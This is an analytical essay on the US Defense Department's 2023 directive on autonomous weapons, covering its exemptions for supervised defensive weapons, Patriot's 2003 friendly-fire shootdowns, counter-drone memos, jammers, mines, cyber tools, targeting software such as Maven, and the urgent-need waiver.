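The US Navy has used the Phalanx gun since 1980 as a last defense against anti-ship missiles. It is a 20-millimeter rotary gun with its own search and tracking radars. In automatic mode, its computer detects an incoming object, works out whether it is a threat and opens fire. The Army has used a land version to shoot down rockets and mortar shells aimed at its bases in Iraq.

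A rough calculation shows why a navy would want a gun that can fire by itself. Some anti-ship missiles fly only a few meters above the waves, so the curve of the earth hides them from a ship's radar until they are close. The radar can first detect such a missile at a distance of about 4.12 × (√a + √m) kilometers, where a is the antenna's height and m the missile's, both in meters. With the antenna at 16 m and the missile at 4 m, the distance is 4.12 × (4 + 2), or 24.7 km. The table assumes that the gun is effective over the last 1.5 km and that an officer needs 10 seconds to check each missile.

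| | Missile at 300 m/s (just below the speed of sound) | Missile at 700 m/s (about twice the speed of sound) |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the horizon to the ship | 82 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Time left if the radar first picks it up at 8 km | 27 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Time within the gun's reach | 5 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Missiles an officer could check one after another, starting at the horizon | 8 | 3 |

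If the radar detects a single slow missile at the horizon, an officer has more than a minute to respond, which is long enough to approve the target and leave only the timing of the burst to the gun. Used this way, Phalanx would be semi-autonomous under the directive. The case for letting it choose its own targets depends on faster missiles, later detection or several missiles at once, which are roughly the situations the exemption describes.

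Supervision can achieve little once the shooting starts. The exemption requires an operator who can stop the gun in time, but it applies to attacks that allow very little time to react. Phalanx can fire up to 4,500 rounds a minute, so it could fire 150 rounds in the two seconds that an alert operator might need to notice a mistake and press a switch. Most of the useful human judgment has to come earlier, when officers decide whether to turn on automatic mode and check whether any friendly aircraft are due back.

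### How the Army came to trust Patriot's automatic mode

Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defense system, has a much longer range than Phalanx and raises the same problem. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives an unusually frank account of it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s.

Patriot has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the radar and computer find and classify an object, but the missile launches only if an operator authorizes it. In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator halts the engagement. The operator can also abort a missile in flight. In the directive's terms, automatic mode makes Patriot an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. A new system with such a mode would not count as semi-autonomous, so it would have to meet the conditions for supervised defense instead.

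One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic for Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles. Safeguard was supposed to fight at the edge of space in the opening minutes of a nuclear war, so it made sense to let the computer run most of the battle and to accept a high risk of error. Patriot operates lower down, where there are many more aircraft and objects are easier to confuse. Hawley calls Patriot's algorithms "brittle", meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The automatic mode also gave operators few chances to influence an engagement short of stopping it.

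When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed after upgrades, beginning in 1988, gave Patriot a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles. Crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and there were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. According to Hawley, the Army came home very confident and increasingly relied on automatic mode. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 on what automation research implied for air defense, and unsuccessfully urged the developers of the system and its training to be cautious.

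### The Tornado and the F/A-18

The United States and four allies deployed about 60 Patriot fire units for the 2003 invasion of Iraq to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside advisers that investigated Patriot's performance for the Pentagon, the units had no assigned role against aircraft, although they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

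Patriots nevertheless shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing the Tornado's crew of two and the F/A-18's pilot. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reported a third incident, in which a Patriot mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed the radar in response. According to the Defense Science Board, the fighter's pilot had mistaken the Patriot battery for an enemy missile site.

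In both shootdowns, Patriot mistook an aircraft for a missile, which the Defense Science Board lists as an anti-radiation missile in one case and a ballistic missile in the other. The aircraft mistaken for a ballistic missile must be the F/A-18, because Hawley traces that shootdown to a false ballistic missile track. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. The Tornado must therefore be the aircraft mistaken for an anti-radiation missile.

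Patriot shot down the F/A-18 after commanders had tried to make the system safer. After the loss of the Tornado, they wanted a second look before anything launched, so they had crews keep their launchers on standby. Patriot could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready status. When the false track appeared, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted to prepare for a possible engagement, but the director's batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The director either did not know which mode they were in or forgot under pressure.

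An Army board of inquiry recommended a formal reprimand for the director because it judged that there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley considered this unfair and an example of hindsight bias. He writes that the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do. The general in charge of the Army's air defense center asked how to keep people alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

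The Defense Science Board identified three main shortcomings:

- **Identification:** the "friend or foe" system, which is supposed to let a battery recognize friendly aircraft by an electronic reply, performed very poorly. Training exercises had already exposed this, and the board was puzzled that nobody had mustered the resolve to fix it.
- **Isolation:** Patriot batteries, radar planes and Aegis ships did not share and match their information as commanders tended to assume, so a battery could be "very much alone".
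- **Operation:** the operating procedure was largely automatic and the Army had trained crews to trust the software, which the board thought a poor match for conditions in Iraq.

The third problem continued after the war. In 2010, seven years after the shootdowns, the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E) still found that Patriot's complexity had "exceeded the current operator capabilities and training".

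### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The mismatch that troubled the board was partly numerical. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the war's main phase, while Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. The board put the ratio at 4,000 friendly flights to each enemy missile.

Patriot had 11 engagements, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18% were mistakes. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called that rate unacceptable. Measured against 41,000 sorties, the two mistaken shootdowns come to one in 20,500, but this is a crude measure because many flights never came near a battery. The share of engagements that are mistakes also depends on how many real targets there are. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine and Patriot had made the same two mistakes, the share would have been about 0.2%.

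The exemption's conditions describe the attack that the weapon is meant to stop, but most of the time no such attack is under way, and friendly aircraft are often overhead. Patriot crews mistook the Tornado and the F/A-18 for time-critical attacks because the software had labeled each aircraft a missile. The limit to time-critical attacks therefore gives little protection against classification errors. Limiting the weapon to materiel targets doesn't help either, since Patriot killed three people while aiming at what it had classified as missiles.

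### Whether this record justifies skipping the review

Patriot's mistakes are evidence against assuming that supervised defensive weapons are safe because a person can switch them off, since that person may not realize that they need to. The mistakes happened nine years before the first directive, so they cannot show that the directive failed. Patriot's crews nominally had the ability to halt an engagement, which the glossary now requires. The Army board believed that the director should have used it, but the director apparently misunderstood what Patriot was about to do.

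There is also a strong case for automation, much of it from the same inquiry. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the missiles caused damage or loss of life. The board called the missile defense "a substantial success" and accepted that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic design. Even Hawley, who had warned against automatic mode for conventional air threats, agrees that ballistic missile engagements are too complex and too quick for a person to control directly. The board recommended more operator oversight and control, along with better identification and communications, but did not propose removing the automation.

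Human Rights Watch, which wants a treaty banning many autonomous weapons, concedes that an exception for local defense against such attacks "may be legitimate", although it mistakenly calls the weapons semi-autonomous. It objects mainly that the Pentagon can still approve weapons that target people.

It is hard to know whether a senior review would have saved the three aircrew. Reviewers check for realistic testing, controls that operators can understand and, at the first stage, risk to non-targets, and Patriot had problems with all three in 2003. But exempt weapons must also meet the testing and control requirements, and the senior officials might have approved Patriot anyway because the Army needed it so badly.

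The timing of the review would also have mattered. In 1984, the officials would have seen a weapon that crews were not supposed to use in automatic mode. The danger grew as the Army gave Patriot a new type of target and changed how crews operated it. Under the 2023 rules, a weapon that has passed the senior review must go back to the officials if its targets or missions change that much. An exempt weapon can change just as much without senior review, as long as its intended use still meets the five conditions. That seems a more serious weakness than the exemption's original presumption of safety, because somebody might reasonably exempt the first version of a weapon, and later versions could then be fielded without any senior official having to review them.

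### Defense by a weapon somewhere else

The 2012 directive had a narrower version of this exemption. ICRAC, a group that campaigns for arms control on military robots, read the exemption in its critique *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* as pre-authorizing fully autonomous kinetic weapons only for local defense of manned installations and platforms. The 2023 text relaxed this in two ways.

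| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted targets | Any, "with the exception of selecting humans as targets" | "Materiel targets" |
| Protecting installations | Static defense of manned installations | Static defense of installations with personnel, including by a networked weapon located elsewhere |
| Protecting crewed platforms | Onboard defense only | Onboard defense, networked defense or both |
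| Protecting uncrewed vehicles and vessels | No exemption | Exempt under paragraph 1.2.d.(3) |

Scharre considers the change in the first row a simplification that keeps the same substance. The addition of networked defense, however, does expand the exemption. Under the old text, the weapon was next to the people it protected, and Scharre points out that they could physically shut it down if it malfunctioned. A Phalanx crew that can no longer control the gun from its console can at least try to cut the power. Under the new text, the launcher defending an air base might stand on an unoccupied hill 20 km away, with its operator in a bunker on the base.

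The Patriot inquiry gives reasons both for and against this change. In 2003, a battery that received good information over a network from radar planes and ships would have been less likely to mistake a fighter for a missile. But the Defense Science Board found that links commanders took for granted were weak or missing. If the link to a remote launcher is poor, its operator may have an inaccurate picture of what it is doing and no other way to stop it.

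The exemption does not cover what should happen when the link fails completely, but under the glossary, an operator must be able to intervene even if the weapon system fails, and jamming and lost communications count as causes of failure. A remote launcher that kept selecting targets after losing contact with its operator would therefore seem not to be operator-supervised. To keep the exemption, engineers would probably have to design it to stop firing when the link drops, which would let an enemy disarm it by jamming. The alternative would be to let it keep operating alone and submit it to the senior review.

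"Local" has also become harder to define. When the weapon had to be on the ship or at the base, its range roughly limited how far away it could attack. A network can include launchers far from the ship or base, each with its own range, and the directive sets no outer limit for them. The directive's flow chart omits the word "local" from its question about this exemption, although the text of the exemption should prevail over the chart.

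### Aircraft and boats with people in them

The exemption allows more lethal force if crewed aircraft count as "materiel targets." The 2023 directive leaves the definition of "materiel" to the *DoD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms*. Scharre reads the term as covering objects such as aircraft, vehicles, rockets and missiles, but not people.

On that reading, a fighter jet is materiel even with a pilot inside. The wording supports this, because the drafters distinguish platforms "with onboard personnel" when describing what the weapon may protect, but don't use those words in the same paragraph to exclude crewed targets. Air defense practice also supports it. In 2013, DOT&E described Patriot's mission as defending forces and critical assets against both missiles and aircraft. If crewed aircraft were not materiel, a new weapon with that mission would lose the exemption once the department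 intended it to choose such aircraft by itself.

The older phrase was arguably a little more ambiguous. It could have been read to cover a weapon that deliberately picks out a crewed bomber, on the grounds that everyone involved knows there are people in it and the weapon is therefore "selecting humans as targets". That was probably never the intention, and the new wording makes that reading harder to defend.

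A crewed boat is materiel for the same reason. The distinction therefore depends on what the weapon aims at and has little to do with who is likely to die. A supervised gun may be exempt if it is meant to stop a truck carrying five attackers towards a gate, but it needs the senior review if it is also meant to shoot the same five people once they get out and run. This makes some sense, because sensors can often recognize a truck, a jet or a missile by its size, speed and heat, whereas telling an attacker from a bystander, or from someone trying to surrender, requires judgment about behavior. But some cases are hard to classify, such as a person on a jet ski, where the rider is most of what a camera would see.

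### A drone boat and a speedboat

Paragraph 1.2.d.(3) covers operator-supervised weapons that select materiel targets to defend "operationally deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and/or vessels". Scharre writes that a supervised weapon like Aegis on an uncrewed vehicle, for example, once needed senior approval but no longer does.

Scharre also notices that this paragraph omits the limits to local defense and to time-critical or saturation attacks. The omission is probably deliberate, since the flow chart leaves them out of the corresponding question too. As a result, the rules restrict a weapon less when it defends a machine than when it defends people.

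Suppose the Navy wants to put a supervised machine gun on a drone boat that patrols a strait. The gun will shoot at any vessel its software classifies as attacking unless an operator, watching by satellite link, orders it to hold fire. A speedboat with four people on board approaches from 5 km away at 40 knots and will arrive in just over four minutes. If the gun reaches 2 km, the operator has nearly two and a half minutes before the speedboat is within range.

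That is enough time to look at the camera, broadcast a warning and decide whether the people aboard are fishermen, smugglers or attackers. A lone boat is hard to call a saturation attack, and four minutes is a long time in missile defense. If the Navy planned to use the gun this way on a crewed patrol boat, the gun would probably need the senior review. On the drone boat it is exempt, because the speedboat is a materiel target and the gun is defending an uncrewed vessel. The table compares this use with some others a service might intend for such a weapon.

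| Intended use | Protecting a crewed patrol boat | Protecting a drone boat |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a missile 30 seconds from impact | Exempt | Exempt |
| Firing on a lone speedboat four minutes away | Probably needs review | Exempt |
| Sinking an armed boat 40 km away that might attack later | Needs review | Unclear; depends on how far "defending" stretches |
| Shooting swimmers who approach with explosives | Needs review | Needs review |

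In the third row, the other limits are gone, so the exemption depends heavily on what counts as "defending". A commander could say that any hostile boat in the strait threatens the drone, and that sinking the boat early is defense. The paragraph does not require the weapon to be on the vessel it protects, so a service could send a cheap drone into contested water and plan to have a weapon elsewhere destroy whatever approached it. This would stretch the meaning of "defending" a long way, and an honest official would presumably refuse to exempt it, but the text contains no distance or time limit that the official could cite.

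There are reasons to treat drones differently. An enemy could tow away an undefended drone boat and study it, because nobody is on board to repel a boarding party. A gun that malfunctions on an uncrewed vessel also endangers no crew there. These reasons justify some automatic defense, but they do not explain why the time limit should disappear. The usual argument for firing without approval is that people will die if the defenders wait, and it is much weaker when only a machine would be lost. A mistake would endanger the people in the speedboat just as much as if the gun were protecting a crew.

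The operator of the drone boat's gun would still have to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, which might well require a warning or forbid firing on an unidentified boat. The directive's requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" would also apply. But because the exemption removes the senior review, none of the three officials would have to consider in advance whether a satellite link and a hold-fire button were enough supervision.

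### Counter-drone weapons

Much of the current spending on weapons of this kind is meant to stop small drones. In July 2026, Brest (2026), in *Catching up on the Pentagon's latest drone moves*, reported two new Pentagon agreements for directed-energy weapons, such as lasers, that could be used against drone swarms. A supervised laser that protects an occupied base from a swarm fits paragraph 1.2.d.(2) about as well as any weapon could. The targets have nobody in them, and a swarm is the obvious modern example of a saturation attack. (A jammer that only disrupts a drone's radio may qualify under the separate exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force.)

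The exemption would not clearly cover a kinetic weapon that, by itself, selects and shoots down a single drone hovering over a base to take pictures. Such a drone may be a serious intelligence problem, but it is not obviously an attack, let alone a time-critical one. The simplest way to avoid the senior review would be to have an operator select each drone, which would make the weapon semi-autonomous. The added delay should seldom matter when the target is loitering.

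Bases in the United States also raise the question of what "local" means. In December 2025 the Secretary signed new guidance on countering drones there, which replaced about ten older memoranda, according to the Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*. Commanders may now extend defensive actions "beyond the physical 'fence line' of an installation", according to the department's summary, quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland*. The guidance covers commanders' authority to act and does not define the directive's terms, but a weapon that engages drones some way outside the fence could still reasonably count as local defense. Patriot's experience is also relevant, because nearly everything in the air around most American bases is harmless, so even a low rate of misclassification could produce more false targets than real ones.

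### Hegseth's counter-drone memo and its correction

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to speed up the approval of counter-drone weapons in a memo dated September 28, 2026. The memo became public on October 2, as Vincent (2026) reported for DefenseScoop in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*. It concerns approvals for weapons that may select their own targets, which raises the question of whether it relaxes the senior review.

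The published accounts of the memo give no sign that it does. The Pentagon's summary, which Newsroom America carried under the title *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026), names four barriers that have delayed these weapons, and the senior review is not one of them:

- **Authority to operate:** officials are to create a single process for the whole department within 30 days, which would cut approval times for tested systems from months to days or weeks.
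- **Radio spectrum:** the chief information officer is to review how units request frequencies and recommend ways to approve them faster.
- **Weapons safety:** the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.
- **Legal review:** lawyers should generally finish within 10 days of receiving the information they need.

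Neither the summary nor DefenseScoop's reports mention Directive 3000.09, and the summary says the memo does not change existing policies on the operational use of counter-drone systems. A weapon that needed the senior review before October 2026 therefore still needs it.

The memo could affect the review indirectly, because some of its instructions apply to "approval authorities" in general. These officials must treat delay as an operational risk and document any refusal. If they have not acted within 30 days, the requester is to notify the Secretary's office. If a counter-drone weapon required senior approval, these instructions might well apply to the three reviewing officials. They would then be under pressure to decide quickly, but nothing in the summary makes a late decision count as an approval. The memo also encourages interim and conditional approvals where tests support a low or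 manageable risk. The directive does not provide for such approvals in the senior review.

The effect on exempt weapons is more immediate, because a supervised laser that skips the senior review must still pass legal and safety reviews, which are among the steps Hegseth wants to shorten. Reusing a safety review makes sense if a second base buys the same laser for the same purpose, but it is riskier if officials overlook a difference in the surroundings, such as a nearby civilian airport, that makes the second use more dangerous.

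Hegseth then issued a "corrected copy" dated November 5. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that it removed references to a deputy general counsel for the office that manages the Pentagon's uncrewed systems. The deletions included a commitment that "a fielding review will be coordinated" with that lawyer's assistance. Because the directive requires senior approval before fielding, a reader might take this deletion for a quiet removal of the review's second stage.

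That reading is unlikely. The deleted line was about which lawyer would help coordinate a review. Under the corrected memo, completed legal reviews go to the general counsel's office through the legal adviser of Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone organization. A footnote describes the change as removing language about the deputy general counsel. The Pentagon did not immediately explain to Vincent why it made the correction. Even if the line did refer to the senior review, deleting it from a memo on counter-drone weapons would not repeal the directive's separate requirement.

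## Jammers, cyber tools and mines: non-lethal force and what the directive leaves out

Paragraph 1.2.d.(4) of the 2023 directive lets autonomous weapons apply "non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets" without senior review, in attack as well as defense. Unlike the exemptions for supervised defense, it doesn't require a person who can stop the weapon. A drone could fly into enemy territory, pick out radars by itself and jam them under this exemption. If it destroyed the radars, as the Harpy does, it would need the review.

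To qualify for this exemption, a weapon must use force that is both non-lethal and non-kinetic, and its targets must be equipment. A gun that shoots only at empty drones does not qualify because bullets are kinetic. A beam that drives people away by causing pain without injury does not qualify because its targets are people. Under the Department of Defense's flow chart, the weapon must "only" apply this kind of force, so a drone that could either jam a radar or crash into it would not qualify either. The directive defines neither "non-lethal" nor "non-kinetic", so it is unclear whether some weapons qualify. The table assumes that nobody supervises the weapon, which rules out the other exemptions.

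| Autonomous weapon | Exempt under 1.2.d.(4)? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Jammer that blocks a drone's radio link | Probably | Radio noise breaks nothing, though the wording raises a doubt explained below |
| Launcher that fires a net at a drone | No | The net is a projectile, so the force is kinetic |
| Bright light that dazzles a drone's camera | Probably | The camera recovers |
| The same light aimed at a boat's crew | No | The targets are people |
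| Laser that burns through a drone's wing | Probably not | It works by physical destruction |
| Microwave weapon that burns out a drone's circuits | Unclear | The damage may be permanent |
| Transmitter that feeds a crewed helicopter false positions to make it crash | No | The force is non-kinetic, but its purpose is lethal |

### The policy on non-lethal weapons

To qualify, a weapon must apply its force "in accordance with" Directive 3000.03E, the Department of Defense's *DoD Executive Agent for Non-Lethal Weapons (NLW), and NLW Policy* (2013). The policy defines a non-lethal weapon as one explicitly designed and primarily used to incapacitate people or equipment immediately while minimizing deaths, permanent injuries and undesired damage. The intended effects should be reversible, as measured by the time and effort the target needs to recover. The term describes a weapon's purpose, and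 the policy accepts that such weapons carry some risk of killing people. Developers must study the weapon's effects on people before forces use it, and the services must arrange a legal review and a check against arms control agreements.

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive does not apply to electromagnetic jamming, interference, intrusion or deception. This is odd, because a jammer is the obvious example of a non-lethal, non-kinetic weapon. The 2012 directive gave "some forms of electronic attack" as its example, but the 2023 text dropped those words.

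A lawyer reading the exemption strictly could argue that nobody can use a jammer "in accordance with" a policy that excludes jammers, and that an autonomous jammer therefore needs the senior review. The 2023 directive's wording gives this argument some support, because it cites the non-lethal policy only "where applicable" when dealing with legal reviews but omits that qualification from the exemption.

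The more natural reading is that a jammer must follow the non-lethal policy only as far as that policy applies, and it hardly applies to jammers. Horowitz described the 2023 text as no major policy change, and sending every autonomous jammer to three senior officials for review would have been a major change. The flow chart also omits the reference to the non-lethal policy. Jammers do have their own rules, and the Department of War's list of current directives, *DoW Issuances*, includes a directive on electronic warfare and another on equipment that counters radio-controlled bombs.

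### A jammer on a roof

Suppose the Army puts an autonomous jammer on the roof of a headquarters in a foreign city. Its receiver picks up a radio signal, and its software compares the signal with a library of known drone links and identifies it as coming from a hostile drone. The jammer then transmits noise on the same frequency until the drone can no longer receive its operator's commands. Nobody approves the choice of target, because many radio links hop between frequencies much faster than a person could follow.

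The effect of jamming depends largely on the drone. Many drones land or fly home when they lose their link, and some hover until the battery runs low. A drone with enough software on board may continue to its target despite the jamming.

A jammed drone may also fall. A 10 kg drone at a height of 100 m has 10 × 9.8 × 100 = 9,800 joules of potential energy, more than five times the muzzle energy of a typical military rifle bullet. Air resistance would absorb some of this, but the drone could still kill somebody in the street, and any explosive on board would increase the danger. One such death would not make the jammer a lethal weapon under the 2013 policy, because the definition depends on design and primary use. The death might still count as an unintended engagement under Directive 3000.09, which includes unacceptable collateral damage in that term and requires designers to reduce the risk.

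The jammer could also affect equipment that nobody meant to target. If it blocks satellite navigation, its noise reaches every receiver in the area that uses the same frequency. The strength of the noise falls with the square of the distance. Suppose engineers want to be sure of blocking a drone 2 km away, so they make the transmitter 100 times stronger than the minimum needed to block an ordinary receiver at that range. It could then block a similar receiver √100, or 10, times as far away, at 20 km, and the area it covers would grow from about 13 to 1,257 square kilometers. Buildings would shield many receivers on the ground and a directional antenna would narrow the affected area, but an airliner approaching the city would have little to shield it.

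Jamming a radar has a similar range of outcomes. At best, an enemy radar loses its picture until the noise stops. If the software mistakes a civilian air traffic radar for a military one, controllers may lose track of aircraft. Even accidental interference can contribute to deaths, as it did when a Patriot battery shot down the F/A-18 in 2003.

The best argument for the exemption is that most of a jammer's effects end when it is switched off. That argument is weaker if nobody is required to supervise it. The directive's general rules help somewhat by requiring clear procedures for deactivating a weapon and limits on the time and area of an engagement. Requiring live supervision would go further without slowing the jammer down, because the supervisor would not have to approve each change of frequency. But the requirement would rule out jammers on drones that fly beyond the range of their radio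 links.

In his corrected counter-drone memo, Hegseth tells officials to record any delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, according to Vincent. This gives officials who worry about civilian interference a reason to say yes.

### Microwave weapons

A high-power microwave weapon sends out an intense burst of radio energy, which creates electric currents in a target's circuits. The burst may make a computer restart or burn the circuits out. Because the weapon fires no projectile, its force is non-kinetic in the usual sense.

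Whether a microwave weapon is non-lethal is harder to settle. Forcing a computer to restart is plainly reversible. A burned-out circuit board falls short of the "gross physical destruction" that the Department of Defense's 2013 policy associates with conventional weapons, and a technician with spare parts could replace it. But under the policy, the target should also be able to return to its earlier "functionality", which is hard to reconcile with a weapon built to ruin electronics permanently. If a service planned to use both a low setting that restarts computers and a high setting that destroys them, the whole weapon would probably have to go to the reviewers because of the word "only" in the flow chart. However, the 2013 policy's list of excluded capabilities does not mention directed-energy weapons, so a microwave weapon may fit the policy better than a jammer does.

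The Pentagon does not appear to have published how it classifies any microwave weapon under this exemption. The classification would often make no difference. If the weapon protects an occupied base from a drone swarm and an operator can stop it, it qualifies as supervised defense even if its force is destructive. The classification matters if the weapon operates unattended or seeks out targets.

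### Weapons and equipment outside the directive

An exempt jammer must still meet the directive's other requirements, but none of the directive applies to equipment outside its scope. The law of war still governs the use of that equipment, and other Pentagon policies may too.

Several of the exclusions are easy to justify. An unguided artillery shell lands roughly where the crew aimed it and does not select a target. Operators steer manually guided munitions, such as some laser-guided weapons, to the target. A fire-and-forget missile guides itself, so this exclusion does not cover it. Unexploded ordnance consists of munitions that have failed to go off.

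The directive excludes unarmed platforms, and Scharre gives the example of a surveillance drone. The 2012 text excluded them only if they were also unmanned, but the current one excludes crewed platforms too. A drone whose only payload is a jammer is harder to classify. If the jammer counts as a weapon, the drone is armed and has to rely on the exemption; otherwise the directive doesn't apply to it. The 2012 directive describes electronic attack as a kind of force, which suggests that the drone is armed.

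### A mine that launches a torpedo

The directive excludes mines but does not define them. A traditional sea mine, which explodes when a ship touches it or passes close by, arguably meets the definition of an autonomous weapon because it attacks without further human intervention. The exclusion spares the Pentagon from putting a very simple device through a review designed for complicated ones.

Some mines are complex weapons. The US Navy's CAPTOR, a Cold War mine, sat moored in deep water, listened for submarines and released a homing torpedo when it detected one. If the Navy built a modern version for use against surface ships and laid it in a strait, the mine might detect a vessel weeks later, match the sound to an enemy destroyer and release its torpedo. Nobody would have chosen that ship or known that it would come. The mine appears to need neither of the senior approvals that an aerial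 drone would need to wait and attack in this way.

The directive does not make clear whether the exclusion for mines still covers the torpedo after launch. One could argue that it covers only the part that waits, and that the launched torpedo falls under the directive, which expressly covers "guided munitions that are capable of automated target selection". That would be a sensible result, but the exclusion applies to "mines" without qualification, and the Navy could reasonably treat the torpedo as part of the mine.

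A mine that damages ships within 50 m threatens an area of about 7,850 square meters. A mine that launches a torpedo with a range of 5 km threatens about 79 square kilometers, an area 10,000 times as large, and neutral ships are more likely to pass through it. The directive's limits on time and area would be useful here, but they do not apply because the directive excludes mines.

The exclusion might also tempt designers to label other weapons that wait for a target as mines. A drone that lies on a rooftop for a week and then flies at the first tank it recognizes has much in common with the torpedo mine. The label would have drawbacks, though, because treaties restrict some kinds of mines, and land mines in particular attract strong political opposition.

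### Why cyber tools are missing

When the Pentagon released the 2023 text, Horowitz explained why it left out cyber systems. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, he believed, correctly, that the original directive had also excluded them. He said that "a number of different policies" already governed their development and use, so the department saw no need for another requirement.

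That is a fair reason if the other policies are demanding enough, but Horowitz did not name them in the remarks DefenseScoop quoted, so it is unclear whether any requires approval at a similar level. There is also a practical case for separate rules. Directive 3000.09 limits weapons by geographic area, which means little for code that spreads through a network, and much of what a cyberattack damages is data, which is not obviously "materiel". Still, malicious code that selects which computers to disable without human input could cut off a hospital's power.

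The line between cyber tools and jammers is also thin, and the directive may treat two counter-drone devices differently even when they can have the same effect. A device that breaks into a drone's control link and orders it to land may count as a cyberspace capability, which would put it outside the directive. A device that jams the same link with noise is probably a weapon exempt from senior review, but its developers must still meet the directive's testing requirements.

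### Software that recommends targets

The 2023 directive added an exclusion for autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". A self-driving supply truck clearly qualifies, but it is much less clear whether software that recommends targets does. The software case matters more because the US military already relies on such software. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, an Army corps using the Maven Smart System needed only 20 people for targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. CSIS reports that Feinberg made Maven, which the company Palantir built, a formal Pentagon program in March 2026.

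On one reading, the directive does not cover Maven because Maven does not fire anything. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive does not extend to software that analyzes intelligence, generates target recommendations or ranks courses of action. The Pentagon has long maintained that Maven is not a weapon, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet that summarized Katrina Manson's investigation for WIRED. Palantir officials argue that clicking a button to send coordinates to a fighter jet is not the same as releasing a munition. CSET quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who wrote in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

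The other reading judges the software by what it does. The directive's glossary lists "cuing potential targets to operators" among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon system, and Maven does this. CSIS argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon depends on the human role in targeting, not on what the system is made of. General Christopher Donahue, a four-star Army commander, answered "Oh, absolutely" when Manson asked him whether Maven was a weapons system.

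The directive takes the term "weapon system" from the *DoD Dictionary*, which has long defined it as one or more weapons with the related equipment and other support they need to be self-sufficient. Targeting software built into a missile battery would seem to qualify. A headquarters program that serves many kinds of weapons, all of which can work without it, probably would not, and Maven looks more like that kind of program. Just Security finds it unclear where AI agents that propose courses of action would fall. The current text probably favors excluding them, and CSIS wants the definition changed to cover such software, which supports that reading.

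Even if Maven counted as a weapon system, it would be semi-autonomous as long as operators selected the targets, and so would not need the senior review. Counting it as one would still bring it under the directive's other rules, including those requiring realistic testing against enemy interference and data sources that personnel can audit. Those rules would help with some of the dangers that Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe, such as an enemy corrupting the training data or feeding the software false sensor readings. They would do less about operators who trust a recommendation too readily because it compresses several steps of analysis into one answer.

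To address that problem, Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose adding guidelines to Directive 3000.09 that would make a specific person accountable for each engagement and require operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, also finds that both autonomous weapons and decision-support software affect the human role in targeting. A proposal in the House of Representatives would extend the policy to mission planning.

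## The waiver for urgent military need

Unlike the exemptions, which depend on how the Pentagon intends to use a weapon, the waiver depends on circumstances. It can therefore apply to any weapon that would otherwise need the senior review, even an unsupervised drone that selects people as targets. Paragraph 4.2 of the Department of Defense's 2023 directive creates the waiver in a single sentence, which leaves officials a lot of discretion in using it.

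### Who can ask, who decides and what the waiver lifts

The paragraph applies "in cases of urgent military need", a phrase the glossary does not define. A commander whose bases are under missile attack has such a need under any interpretation. The wording does not require fighting to have started, but it is less clear whether a service has an urgent need if it fears that China will field better drones in five years.

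The under secretaries for policy, for research and engineering, and for acquisition and sustainment, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, may each request a waiver. The same four take part in the reviews, but the waiver paragraph does not tie them to particular stages. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment has no vote in the review before formal development, but could apparently request a waiver of it. Field commanders, service secretaries and manufacturers cannot request a waiver and would have to persuade one of the four to do so.

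The paragraph also doesn't require officials to request the waiver before a review. If the Vice Chairman and one under secretary want to approve a drone but the under secretary for policy refuses, the drone fails the review, because all three must agree. Either supporter could then apparently request a waiver by citing urgent military need. A Deputy Secretary might well be reluctant to overrule a colleague this way, but the text does not forbid it.

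The Deputy Secretary, who outranks all three under secretaries, decides whether to grant a waiver. The same office issued the directive; Carter signed the 2012 version as Deputy Secretary, and Kathleen Hicks signed the 2023 version.

A waiver lifts "the requirements in this section and Paragraph 1.2.c", meaning the two approvals and the list of points that the reviewers must verify. Presumably the Deputy Secretary may also waive only some of these, such as the first approval. The paragraph sets no time limit or conditions, though a Deputy Secretary could limit a waiver to one operation or to 90 days. It does not require written reasons, consultation with the other reviewers or public notice.

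### The 2012 waiver was narrower

The Department of Defense's original directive also contained a waiver, with several differences in wording.

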